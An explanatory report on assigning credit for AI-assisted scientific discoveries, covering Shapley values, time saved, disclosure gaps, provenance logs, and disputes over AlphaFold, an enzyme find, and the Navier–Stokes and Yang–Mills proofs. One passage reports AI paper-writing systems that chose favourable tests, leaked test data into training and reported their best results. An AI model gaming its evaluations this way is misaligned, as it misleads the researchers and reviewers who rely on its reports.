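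The Shapley value also depends on how many contributors are counted. Suppose that the company that built the AI counts as a third contributor, and that the AI and the company can achieve nothing without each other. Together they still have a 0.2 chance of making the discovery without the mathematician, and all three have a 0.7 chance. The Shapley value now gives each of them 0.7/3, or about 0.23. The mathematician's credit falls from 0.3 to 0.23 only because the AI and the company are now counted separately.

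Shapley values are hard to calculate for large teams of AI agents, because the formula needs the chance of success for every possible group of contributors. With 60 contributors there are 2^60 groups, about a billion billion. Researchers can estimate the values from a random sample of the orders in which contributors could join, but they would still need a believable success rate for each group in the sample. The problem may become pressing if agents start to pay each other. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes markets in which people and AI agents trade scientific resources, and argues that such markets need formal ways to price contributions and assign credit.

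### When two laboratories find the same result

Multiple discovery creates the opposite problem to teamwork, as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi formulated the hypothesis in 1999. It held that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions with three terms each. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI's refutation with a computer-checked proof, and Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic released its own refutation that month. According to its *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

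If either OpenAI's or Anthropic's system had not existed, the other would still have refuted the hypothesis. Neither system was necessary, so both fail King's counterfactual condition, and the loss from removing either one is close to zero. Applied mechanically, the method therefore gives AI no credit for a result that two AI systems produced.

The Shapley value works better here. If each laboratory was certain to succeed, whichever joined first would add the whole result and the other would add nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each half. The shares sum to the whole result, but they still depend on who is included in the calculation. If a third company announced that it already had an unpublished refutation, each share would fall to a third.

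Such cases are becoming common in AI-assisted mathematics. Tian and Narayanan describe several proofs of the Courtade–Kumar conjecture, which concerns how much one yes-or-no fact about a string of random bits can reveal about a noisy copy of the string. Three groups posted proofs in September 2026, and a fourth proof is in a collection OpenAI has made public. One group worked with ChatGPT and another mainly with Gemini. Two groups, both with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 models, also disproved a conjecture about sending data through networks. They did so at about the same time, using different constructions.

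In the network case, the result did not depend on either group, but it might have depended on GPT-6. Anyone making a counterfactual claim therefore has to specify what is removed. Removing one laboratory, one company's models or every AI system gives three different answers, and only the last concerns the share of AI as a whole.

### Measuring the time saved

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by measuring how much sooner a discovery came:

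time saved = expected date without the contributor − actual date

OpenAI's system alone brought forward the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by perhaps a few days or weeks, because a rival already had the core algorithm. AI as a whole may have brought it forward by years or decades, since people had not refuted the hypothesis in the 27 years after it was formulated. Simpler proofs followed within days, which suggests that a human proof may have been closer than those 27 years imply, though simplifying a proof is much easier than finding one, especially when everyone knows that the answer exists.

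A stronger result can also supersede an earlier one. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased version of Claude had improved a long-standing result on the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. In August, Claude raised the proportion of these zeros proven to lie on the line. In November, an AI-assisted proof of the whole hypothesis raised it to 100%. Without Claude's improvement, mathematicians would have gone without the better bound for about three months.

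The hard part is estimating when people would have made the discovery without AI. One approach starts from a list of open problems that specialists considered comparable before AI could solve any of them. If people solved 3 out of 100 such problems a year, each problem had about a 3% chance of being solved in any given year. The average wait would be about 33 years and the median about 23. A forecaster could then credit an AI that solved one of these problems with saving about 33 years.

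That figure would probably be too high, because AI tends to solve the easiest problems on a list first, and people would have solved those sooner than average. Correcting for this requires a list made in advance, with specialists' estimates of each problem's difficulty and expected solution date. It also requires a record of AI's failed attempts and dated logs from rival groups. Without those logs, no one could date Claude's refutation to ten days before OpenAI's release.

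Anecdotes are a poor way to estimate AI's share of a discovery. Willison (2026) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had been working on a problem for several weeks when Claude Opus 4.6 solved it. The time he had already spent doesn't show whether he would have solved it the next day or never.

In experimental fields, time saved at one stage may be lost at a later one. If an AI finds a drug candidate a year early, the drug arrives at most a year sooner, and the gain is smaller if the candidate then waits for a place in a trial. Tomašev and colleagues similarly note that a new molecule from an AI may still need a decade of clinical testing.

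### How the human share disappears

People do much of their work on a discovery before the AI starts or after it stops, so an account of the AI's run leaves that work out. *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II* (2020) observed that researchers often glossed over the work of defining an objective and narrowing the range of possibilities for a machine to search. Large language models have made narrowing the search easier, but people still choose most of the problems. Tian and Narayanan grade all 24 results in their sample F-0, meaning that people formulated the question. The sample is small and covers one field, and they caution that it sets no limit on what AI may do in future.

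Even a very small human contribution can be decisive. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis began when Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked it to make a serious attempt. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner asked it to try again. This time it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands, and found the improved bound. Anthropic puts the total output at 31 million tokens, the word fragments that language models produce. Sumner wrote a negligible share of the text and none of the mathematics, but Claude would not have found the bound then if Sumner had given up after the first session.

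Papers also rarely describe the human work of checking, because readers usually assume that authors have verified their own proofs. Vincent Tan, who used AI on two papers about wireless channels, did state that he had independently verified every statement and proof, which Tian and Narayanan call unusually explicit. By contrast, Dimitris Papailiopoulos said that he did not fully understand the proof that AI agents had produced for him about a channel that deletes bits. Tian and Narayanan graded the proof's reasoning A-0. Without such statements, readers could not tell the two cases apart.

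People sometimes repair an AI's work as it goes along, and readers who see only the finished product will tend to miss the repairs. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research, warns that polished output easily leads people to credit a system with more autonomy than the evidence supports. King argues that a system should not get credit for high autonomy if experts invisibly fix its reasoning. King would classify interventions by importance, because replacing a bottle of reagent matters much less than supplying the central idea.

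People's largest hidden contribution may be to the model's training. A language model learns from papers, textbooks and code that people wrote, and from feedback and exercises that its developers designed. When Anthropic reports that Claude found an algorithm with no human input, it is describing only the run, not the decades of published work on 3-SAT before it. Human mathematicians also learn from earlier work without sharing credit with every teacher, so the training is no reason to deny the model credit, but it does make it harder to decide whether an idea was new. The model may have combined known facts in a way nobody had thought of, which King accepts as creative, or it may have retrieved an argument from an obscure paper.

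### How the AI share disappears

Authors hide the AI's share mainly by not reporting it. Caparelli Piochi compares estimates of AI use with how often authors disclose it.

| Source of the estimate | Estimated use | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues: 950,000 papers, computer science venues, 2023–2024 | 9–16% of papers | Under 3% |
| Dergaa and colleagues: survey of 416 researchers, 2023 | 37%, for manuscripts | 14% |

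On these figures, authors disclosed AI use in at most a third of the computer science papers where they probably used it, and in a little over a third of the survey cases. Caparelli Piochi blames incentives. Many authors won't report what an AI did if they get no benefit from reporting it and can take full credit by staying silent.

The figures are several years old. Since then, AI use has grown enormously and more journals have begun to require disclosure, so the gap could now be wider or narrower. The estimates also mostly concern writing. An author who doesn't disclose a chatbot's help with grammar distorts the record of discovery very little, and may have thought it too trivial to mention. For hypotheses and proofs, the gap could be smaller because AI's help is harder to overlook, or larger because authors have more credit to lose.

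Disclosure can also be too vague to use. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) examined the AI-use statements of 160 papers. In 61 of them, the AI had helped mainly with the text or with tasks such as literature searches and figures. Most of the 160 statements presented the AI as a helper, but some were unclear about what it had done. The study assigned the unclear ones the lowest level of AI contribution that their wording allowed. Any count of AI contributions that follows this sensible rule will be a minimum.

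Even authors who credit AI for a discovery often don't explain how they used it. For 11 of their 24 results, Tian and Narayanan could not tell whether the authors had given the model a single prompt, worked with it for weeks or run an automated search. In two cases, the authors said that GPT-5.5 Pro had found a counterexample to a conjecture but did not describe how they had used it.

AI's share of a discovery may also show up as a smaller share of co-authors credited with particular tasks. Bianchini and Coroama examined the CRediT statements of about 117,000 papers published in PLOS ONE from 2018 to 2025. In teams whose members had not worked together before, the share of co-authors credited with writing was about 3 percentage points lower in 2025 than in 2022, and the share credited with ideas was about 2.7 points lower. Both shares hardly changed in long-standing teams. One would expect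 this pattern if AI had taken over some tasks that co-authors used to share, but Bianchini and Coroama cannot attribute the change to AI because they did not know which researchers used it.

### What a provenance record must hold

Both families of methods depend on a provenance record, a log that shows who did what. King would preserve prompts, retrieved information, intermediate hypotheses, model outputs, criticisms, experimental decisions and human interventions. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, adds the technical details needed to repeat the work and a named person responsible for verifying each AI contribution. A record that also supported counterfactual estimates would contain at least the following.

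| Item in the record | Use in estimating shares |
|---|---|
| Who proposed the question, and in what words | Separates choosing a problem from solving it |
| Every prompt, output and command, with its time | Locates the decisive idea and dates it against rivals |
| Papers and data that the AI retrieved | Helps to distinguish a new idea from a known one |
| Failed attempts, including whole abandoned sessions | Gives a success rate instead of a single success |
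| Human corrections, sorted by importance | Reveals repairs to the AI's reasoning |
| Links from data and analyses to each conclusion | Shows which contributions the result relies on |
| Names of the people who checked each part | Credits verification |
| Model version, instructions, settings and random seeds | Allows others to run the AI again |

Software should collect most of this automatically. Mo argues that people cannot document the work afterwards when an agent may try 10,000 configurations overnight. The AI's own account of its reasoning is also unreliable, because it may not match what the AI did, and unlike a human colleague, the AI has no reputation to lose. Anthropic published Claude's explanation of how it reached the bound on the zeros, but by Mo's standard, the log of its 2,400 commands would be better evidence.

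Logs can also reveal errors that can't be seen in the finished paper. Mo cites Luo and colleagues' evaluation of two AI systems that write research papers. The systems chose favourable tests, let test data leak into training and reported the best of several results. The evaluators needed the logs and code to detect this.

A complete log may be too long to read. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes a method for turning the log of a finished collaboration into a short report. The report numbers the substantive exchanges, quotes the human word for word, and lists the human's and the AI's contributions to each turning point in two columns. It also counts how often each changed the other's course, though the paper warns that these counts do not measure authorship. A person who changed the AI's course ten times over formatting would have a higher count than one who changed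 it once with the key idea.

Records from different projects are hard to combine unless they identify the AI in the same way. *AICID* (2026) proposes unique identifiers for AI contributors, similar to those that human researchers have. One AI entity, Project Rachel, has published more than a dozen papers and been invited to review another. Bibliographic databases have no reliable way to mark such an author as a machine. Identifiers could also settle whether successive versions of a model count as one contributor.

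Keeping these records takes up storage, may expose patients' data or unpublished ideas, and gives researchers more to manage. Companies may also refuse to publish logs that would help their competitors, and the companies with the strongest models have the most to protect.

With a good record, researchers could still run an experiment that historians of science have never been able to do. They could give the same model the same problem a hundred times, with and without the human's hints, and measure how often it succeeds. The observed rate would replace the guess of 0.2 in the Shapley example. They could not repeat the test with the mathematician, who now knows the proof, but they could give the problem to others who had not seen it. The test would require the original version of the model, because a later one might have learned the answer from the published paper. Companies often retire models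 within a year or two, so the experiment may be impossible well before a prize committee considers the discovery.

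## Four discoveries with disputed or divided credit

In September and October 2026, AI companies announced three discoveries: an enzyme system that Claude found in the DNA of viruses, a proof about the flow of fluids and a proof about quantum fields. Outsiders soon disputed the credit for each, asking how much the AI had relied on the work of people the company had not credited. Three prize juries have already had to answer the same question about AlphaFold.

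### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in the laboratory can take months or years. The biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed in the 1960s that the order of the amino acids is enough to determine the shape of some proteins, so in principle a program could predict the shape from the order. Since 1994, computational biologists have tested such programs every two years in CASP, a competition whose entrants predict structures that experimenters have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold came first in 2018. A redesigned version won in 2020 with a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best program.

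AlphaFold first searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. A neural network combines this evidence with patterns learned from known structures to predict where each atom sits. Other scientists had worked on the evolutionary evidence for years, and in 2011 Debora Marks, Chris Sander and colleagues used it to predict how proteins fold without a known structure as a template.

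People chose the problem, designed the network and picked the training data. The program supplied the mapping from sequence to shape, which nobody could have written by hand. An early version also generated some of the training data by predicting about 350,000 structures, and the developers trained the final version on the most confident of these along with measured structures.

The measured structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971 that held about 170,000 structures in 2020. Its American managers have estimated that an average structure would cost about $100,000 to replace, which would put the cost of replacing the whole collection at about $17 billion. Some scientists complained that the people who had done this work did not share in the Nobel Prize.

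How much credit the experimenters deserve depends on how one counts them. Researchers who rebuilt AlphaFold as an open program, OpenFold, found that it could learn a surprising amount from only about 1,000 protein chains. Suppose any 1,000 structures would have been enough, and each of the 170,000 structures counts as a separate contributor. If the contributors join in a random order, AlphaFold's builders join after the thousandth structure 99.4% of the time and so add the whole result. Their Shapley value is therefore 99.4%, and all the experimenters together get 0.6%. If the databank instead counts as one contributor, it gets half.

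The 2021 paper in *Nature* had 34 authors, 19 of them marked as equal contributors. Its contribution statement lists Demis Hassabis and John Jumper as leaders of the research. It credits the idea for the project to Hassabis, Richard Evans, Andrew Senior and Koray Kavukcuoglu, and the idea of using one network to go all the way from sequence to structure to Jumper, Evans and Senior. The Nobel committee chose the two leaders. Evans, who is on both lists, received no share. David Baker was the third laureate, and the rules allow no more than three.

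Before the Nobel, two other juries had also chosen Hassabis and Jumper, who won a Breakthrough Prize 14 months after the paper and a Lasker after 26. The Nobel came after 39 months. Prizes rarely come this quickly, and CASP probably explains part of the speed, because a blind test had settled most doubts before the paper appeared. DeepMind also released its predictions free of charge, more than 200 million of them by 2022, so biologists could compare them with proteins they knew well. By the time of the Nobel announcement, over two million people had used AlphaFold.

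### Claude's enzyme system

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had discovered a new enzyme system in 21 hours. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) describes the find as an unusual pattern in viral DNA that agents at the company's biology laboratory picked out. Nobody yet knows what the enzymes do.

The objection came from a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, who said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he also said the team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work. The dispute was still going on in early October.

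The overlap might have arisen because Claude's developers trained it on the team's conversations, or because the agents came across the team's work during the search. Claude might also have found the pattern independently, since biologists search the same public collections of viral genomes. In that case the enzymes would be an ordinary multiple discovery.

A model does not necessarily learn from the work that users share with it. In 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on the conversations of users who allowed it, while its commercial terms excluded customers' data. Whether it could have trained on the Copenhagen biologists' conversations would therefore depend largely on their account type and settings. A log of the 21-hour run would include any document the agents retrieved, but not what the model had learned in training. Researchers could test for that by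 giving the same genomes to a model that Anthropic trained before the conversations. If the older model also found the pattern, Claude would not have needed the team's help. A failure would be harder to interpret, because older models are usually weaker.

Even if nothing leaked, the Copenhagen team could lose priority to a rival that announced the result before their paper was ready. But the history of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that became a gene-editing tool, suggests that most of the credit is still available and may go to whoever works out what Claude's enzymes do, who could be from neither group. Japanese researchers reported CRISPR's odd repeated DNA in 1987 without knowing what it was for. In 2005, Francisco Mojica and others noticed that the sequences between the repeats matched viruses, and in 2007 an experiment confirmed that bacteria use them for defence. Emmanuelle Charpentier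 and Jennifer Doudna turned the system into a tool in 2012 and won the Nobel Prize for it in 2020, which neither Mojica nor the Japanese researchers shared.

### The Navier–Stokes equations

#### What OpenAI proved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is any outside force. The left side is the fluid's acceleration, and the right side adds up what causes it. Mathematicians have long wondered whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, or "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The institute accepts a proof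 of any one of four statements.

| Statement | Where the fluid is | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth |
| B | A box that repeats in every direction | None | Every smooth flow stays smooth |
| C | All of space | Smooth | Some flow breaks down |
| D | A box that repeats in every direction | Smooth | Some flow breaks down |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced that the company's system had proved C and D, with a formal version in the proof assistant Lean. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force pushes it into a vortex that spirals inward and stretches long and thin. As the vortex shrinks, it spins faster without limit, although its total energy stays finite.

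Rearranging the equation makes clear why this was hard:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p

A mathematician can write down almost any flow, including one that blows up, and use this formula to calculate the force that would produce it. Normally the force blows up too, so the example proves nothing interesting. OpenAI's agents found a flow in which the terms on the right become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force f stays smooth.

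A and C could both be true, so the proof does not establish whether a fluid can blow up when no force acts on it. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* introduces the result as the second solution of a Millennium problem. The magazine's further coverage explains that the problem is solved as written, but that many experts think of it without the force, and some may call the solution a loophole. The force was in the official statement for 26 years, so OpenAI broke no rule by using it. The unforced question remains open, and it is unclear whether the method can be extended to it.

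#### How the agents found it

OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. They split the agents into groups and gave some groups statements A and B and other groups statements C and D.

The researchers also tried some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, and found a flow that blows up with no outside force. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to combine the most useful ideas, and passed these on. They also switched to a better-trained version of the model partway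 through. The successful group, about 10,000 agents working at once, finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. Checking in Lean took another 17 hours.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, roughly 4,000 times as many as Claude wrote while improving the bound on the Riemann zeros. The agents found the mathematics, while OpenAI's staff acted as a research director would, choosing the problem, moving people around and spreading good ideas. Journalists described this division of labour in different ways. Quanta Magazine's headline, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, credits AI, while the line beneath it credits mathematicians at OpenAI.

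#### The dispute

The rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but was collaborating with Buckmaster privately. With a great deal of help from Claude and OpenAI's models, they had proved that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force, but they had not solved a Millennium problem. OpenAI's researchers believed the rumour that they had, tried to match it, and solved the problem themselves.

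| Date in 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge, by Buckmaster's account | OpenAI, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Find the proof for forced Euler | |
| 22 August | Verify it in Lean | |
| 28 August | | Has a new model in training |
| 1 September | | Hears the rumours and starts work |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI | |
| 5 September | | Agents find the Navier–Stokes proof |
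| 6 September | Buckmaster speaks to OpenAI staff | Finishes the Lean check and contacts the pair |
| 8 September | | Publishes the proof |

Buckmaster was suspicious partly because of the word "forced". He and Alpöge had quietly chosen the same route to the Clay problem, and he knew of almost nobody else working on it. He had also put all their drafts into Codex. He says that when he asked whether OpenAI's model had used them, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told him the model had not looked up user data but did not answer when asked about training. Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and was not accusing anyone.

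OpenAI denied the allegations. It said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before the pair released it, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. The company thought it unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but said it could not rule this out.

The choice of a forced flow is weak evidence of a leak. Statements C and D have been in the Clay Institute's description since 2000, so anyone who assigned agents to all four statements would have had some looking for a forced blow-up. Also, unlike the pair's Euler result, the agents' result needs no force. Unforced blow-up is generally harder to prove, since a mathematician who can choose the force has more freedom. None of this shows what was in the training data.

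By OpenAI's own account, the rumour prompted its whole effort, so the pair affected the date of the proof even if no agent saw any of their work. They may also have been close to a proof themselves. Buckmaster said they believed they had a blow-up for a version of the Navier–Stokes equations with weakened viscosity, though they had not finished checking it. If they would soon have reached the full equations, OpenAI's system saved very little time.

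The two sides also disagreed about how to divide credit fairly. OpenAI says it offered on 6 September to publish at the same time as the pair and to recognise their priority. Buckmaster says that one proposal was for him to write the paper on the Navier–Stokes result alone, acknowledging OpenAI's model, and that Bubeck wanted Alpöge left out. This would have given Buckmaster credit for mathematics that neither he nor his collaborator had done, in a proof he had not seen, and he declined. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* takes its title from the reply Buckmaster says he received in the 6 September meeting, after he had threatened to go public.

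OpenAI later recognised the pair's priority on forced Euler and said it would not claim the Millennium Prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* argues that a company does not usually offer priority to people whose allegation it considers baseless. But OpenAI says it made the offer before Buckmaster went public, when it still thought the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, so the offer is not good evidence that the company accepted the complaint.

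Buckmaster gave the main credit for the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years constructing blow-ups with rougher forces. He also said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. OpenAI's discussion of concurrent work names Buckmaster and Alpöge but not Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they may have drawn on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's public papers.

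The consequences may reach far beyond fluids. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points out that researchers now have to ask whether they can safely use the leading companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. Scientists who decide they can't will either forgo the best models or wait until after publication to use them, when the help is less useful.

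### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

In 1954, Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published a theory of fields whose force-carrying particles also act on each other. Physicists use it to describe the strong nuclear force and, in a different form, the weak one. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) lists four Nobel Prizes in physics that depend on it, awarded in 1979, 1999, 2004 and 2013. Yang and Mills never won for it, though Yang shared the 1957 prize for other work.

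Physicists' calculations with the theory agree very well with experiment, but nobody had shown that its quantum version makes sense mathematically in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. A common approach is to replace space and time with a grid of points, where everything is well defined, and then shrink the spacing to zero. It is hard to prove that the predictions approach a limit and that the limit has the properties a quantum theory needs. In the 1980s, Tadeusz Bałaban published a long series of papers that controlled part of this process. The Clay Institute's problem asks for a proof that the theory exists and has a "mass gap", meaning its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

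On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved existence for the pure theory, which includes the force carriers but not matter. The mass gap remained open. The Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics' *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* describes the proof as part of the model's larger result about the strong force with matter included and about completions of the Standard Model of particle physics.

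OpenAI handled this release differently from the one in September. DoNews reports that OpenAI assigned outside experts, called shepherds, to each of its three main discoveries. Each group was to understand and verify the proof, explain it to others, check its references to earlier work and decide how to release it. David Gross, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics, chaired the Yang–Mills group. One member was Arthur Jaffe, who with Edward Witten had written the Clay Institute's description of the problem.

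#### Three objections

Mathematicians first objected to the secrecy. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking that the definitions in the Lean version matched the standard ones and hoped to release it the following week. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the 1,147-page written proof would come later. The Lean version came out on 10 November. Two days later, Linford (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that the committee had affirmed it.

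On 25 November the committee gave way on the rest and released everything OpenAI had sent, marking each item as unassessed and listing the problems it knew about. It still believed a short, fixed delay was valuable, but conceded that the group applying such a policy should not also set it. It proposed that a professional society hold the discussion.

The committee itself raised the second objection, that the theorem was too weak. Lean cannot catch that fault, because a definition that leaves out a condition might also fit some simpler theory, and a proof that such a theory exists would be valid but irrelevant. The formal theorem OpenAI first offered did not quite establish that the theory its model had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

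Most of OpenAI's October results have not had this kind of attention. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, counts 722 papers in the release, about 45% of which include Lean code. It recommends testing AI-written code before relying on it, and notes that in many cases nobody had yet done so systematically.

The third objection from Douglas and colleagues was that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited". They did not name the people concerned, so we can only guess whether Bałaban was one of them. The finding carries weight because OpenAI had chosen the committee, and a committee trying to please the company would have had little reason to publish it. The committee is recruiting experts to help review the attribution of every proof it has received.

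Lean doesn't check where an idea came from, so a model can borrow a published argument without credit and still produce a valid formal proof. Specialists have to read the proof and recognise the argument. But because the earlier work is published, they can compare the two, so the omission is much easier to correct than a suspected leak of private drafts.

### The four cases side by side

| Discovery | Autonomy | Dependence on human work | Time to recognition |
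|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low: people designed and trained a program for one task | Very heavy, but public and documented | 14 months to a first major prize, 39 to a Nobel |
| Enzyme system | Agents searched for 21 hours at Anthropic's laboratory | In dispute: a team says it shared matching research with Claude | None so far, with the function unknown |
| Navier–Stokes | Agents found the proof while staff steered the search | A rumour prompted it, and OpenAI cannot exclude an effect of user data on training | Days for the result, no prize |
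| Yang–Mills | A model produced the proof | Earlier work lacks proper credit | About two weeks to the committee's approval, no prize |

AlphaFold is the least autonomous of these systems and the only one whose makers have won a major prize, partly because it had a five-year head start. The Navier–Stokes agents had much more freedom, but OpenAI's account of them is also the most detailed, and it includes many human decisions that a shorter announcement would have left out. The Yang–Mills committee examined the proof's correctness and attribution, not how the model produced it, so its approval is not evidence of how autonomous the model was.

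AlphaFold probably relied on human data more directly than the others did, yet it caused the mildest dispute. Its developers stated that they had trained it on structures released by 30 April 2018, and anyone can look up what the Protein Data Bank held on that date. Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can do the same for their general language models, whose training data may include private conversations. A log of the run would not settle the enzyme or Navier–Stokes disputes, because they concern what the model had learned before the run. To settle them, the companies would have to record which users' conversations went into training and let an outsider check.

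Mathematicians now accept a result far sooner than they agree on credit for it. The Yang–Mills committee approved the formal proof about two weeks after the announcement, but a month after the announcement it was still reviewing attribution. The Clay Institute's rules allow for this. The institute considers a solution only after it has been in print for two years, and it may include in the award people whose earlier insights were crucial. Grigori Perelman turned down the first Millennium Prize in 2010, partly because he thought Richard Hamilton had contributed as much as he had to solving the Poincaré conjecture. If the institute takes up the Navier–Stokes proof, it could not make an award before late 2028, and it would have to decide what Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa contributed.

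## Measuring whether discovery as a whole has sped up

Nobody has to settle the credit for Navier–Stokes or the enzyme system to ask whether scientists and their machines, taken together, are making discoveries faster than before. A researcher can count discoveries of some kind over many years, extend the old trend forward and look for a bend at about the time AI became useful. If y(t) is the logarithm of the count at time t, and t₀ is the date of the suspected bend, the model is

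y(t) = a + b × t + d × max(0, t − t₀)

Here a sets the starting level, b is the growth rate before t₀, and d is the change in slope after t₀. If d is zero, discoveries are coming no faster than the old trend predicts, even if AI now does half the work.

The method counts both automation and augmentation, and it works even if authors don't disclose that they used AI. However, anything else that changed near t₀ also bends the trend line. Prizes come too late, so researchers count things that reach the public record quickly, such as software flaws, solved problems, speed records and papers.

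### Public records of discovery

Cunningham and Rush (2026), in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, gathered the widest collection of such series for METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. They marked January 2026 as the possible breakpoint and published in August, so they had about seven months of data after it. They count any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, including a rewritten program that runs faster, so very few of the items are major discoveries. AI agents collected and analysed the data. Cunningham and Rush audited the results but expect some mistakes remain.

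They concluded that people were finding software vulnerabilities much faster than before and solving mathematical problems somewhat faster. They saw no clear change in optimisation, the search for faster or more efficient methods.

#### Software flaws

In the table, the pace column scales each 2026 count to a full year and compares it with 2025.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Pace compared with 2025 | 2026 flaws credited to AI |
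|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

AI accounts for much of the rise in flaws found in cURL and OpenSSL, but only 1.3% of the Microsoft flaws are credited to it even in part. Researchers may have used AI without saying so, or more of them may have been looking for flaws. The slope alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

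Counting flaws also gives a trivial bug the same weight as a dangerous one. In the first half of 2026, the number of known vulnerabilities grew by 45% compared with the previous six months, while the number that attackers had exploited grew by only 10%. Attackers may take months or years to exploit a flaw, so the 10% figure will probably rise.

The cURL data suggest that trivial bugs account for only part of the increase in flaws found. Its maintainers rated 7 of the 9 flaws in 2025 as low severity, and 22 of the 36 in 2026. The number of more serious flaws rose from 2 in all of 2025 to 14 in less than six months of 2026. AI was credited with only 3 of those 14, and most of the rest came from people who did not report using it. Most of the flaws credited to AI were low severity.

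#### Open problems in mathematics

Papers are the easiest mathematical output to count. In January 2026, mathematicians posted 377 papers in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, to the preprint server arXiv, close to the 2025 monthly average of 368. In July they posted 743. The rise seems to have been sudden. In June, *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) described only weak and recent growth in arXiv papers outside the AI category. Within that category, the number of papers had more than quadrupled in recent years.

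AI makes papers easier to write, so a doubling of papers could mean twice as many results, the same results split across more papers, or more work that nobody would have bothered to write up before. Counting how many problems on a list of open problems get solved avoids this ambiguity because experts chose the problems in advance.

| List | Problems | Solved by August 2026 | Solved with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
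| David Hilbert's, 1900 | 28, counting parts separately | 12, the latest in 1998 | 0 |
| Stephen Smale's, 1998 | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| Millennium Prize Problems, 2000 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben Green's, since 2018 | 101 | 16, one of them only in part | 2 |
| Open Problems Project, in computational geometry | 78 | 17, of which 13 by 2010 | 0 |

The AI solution on Smale's list is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a map built from polynomials can be reversed. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found it with Claude in July.

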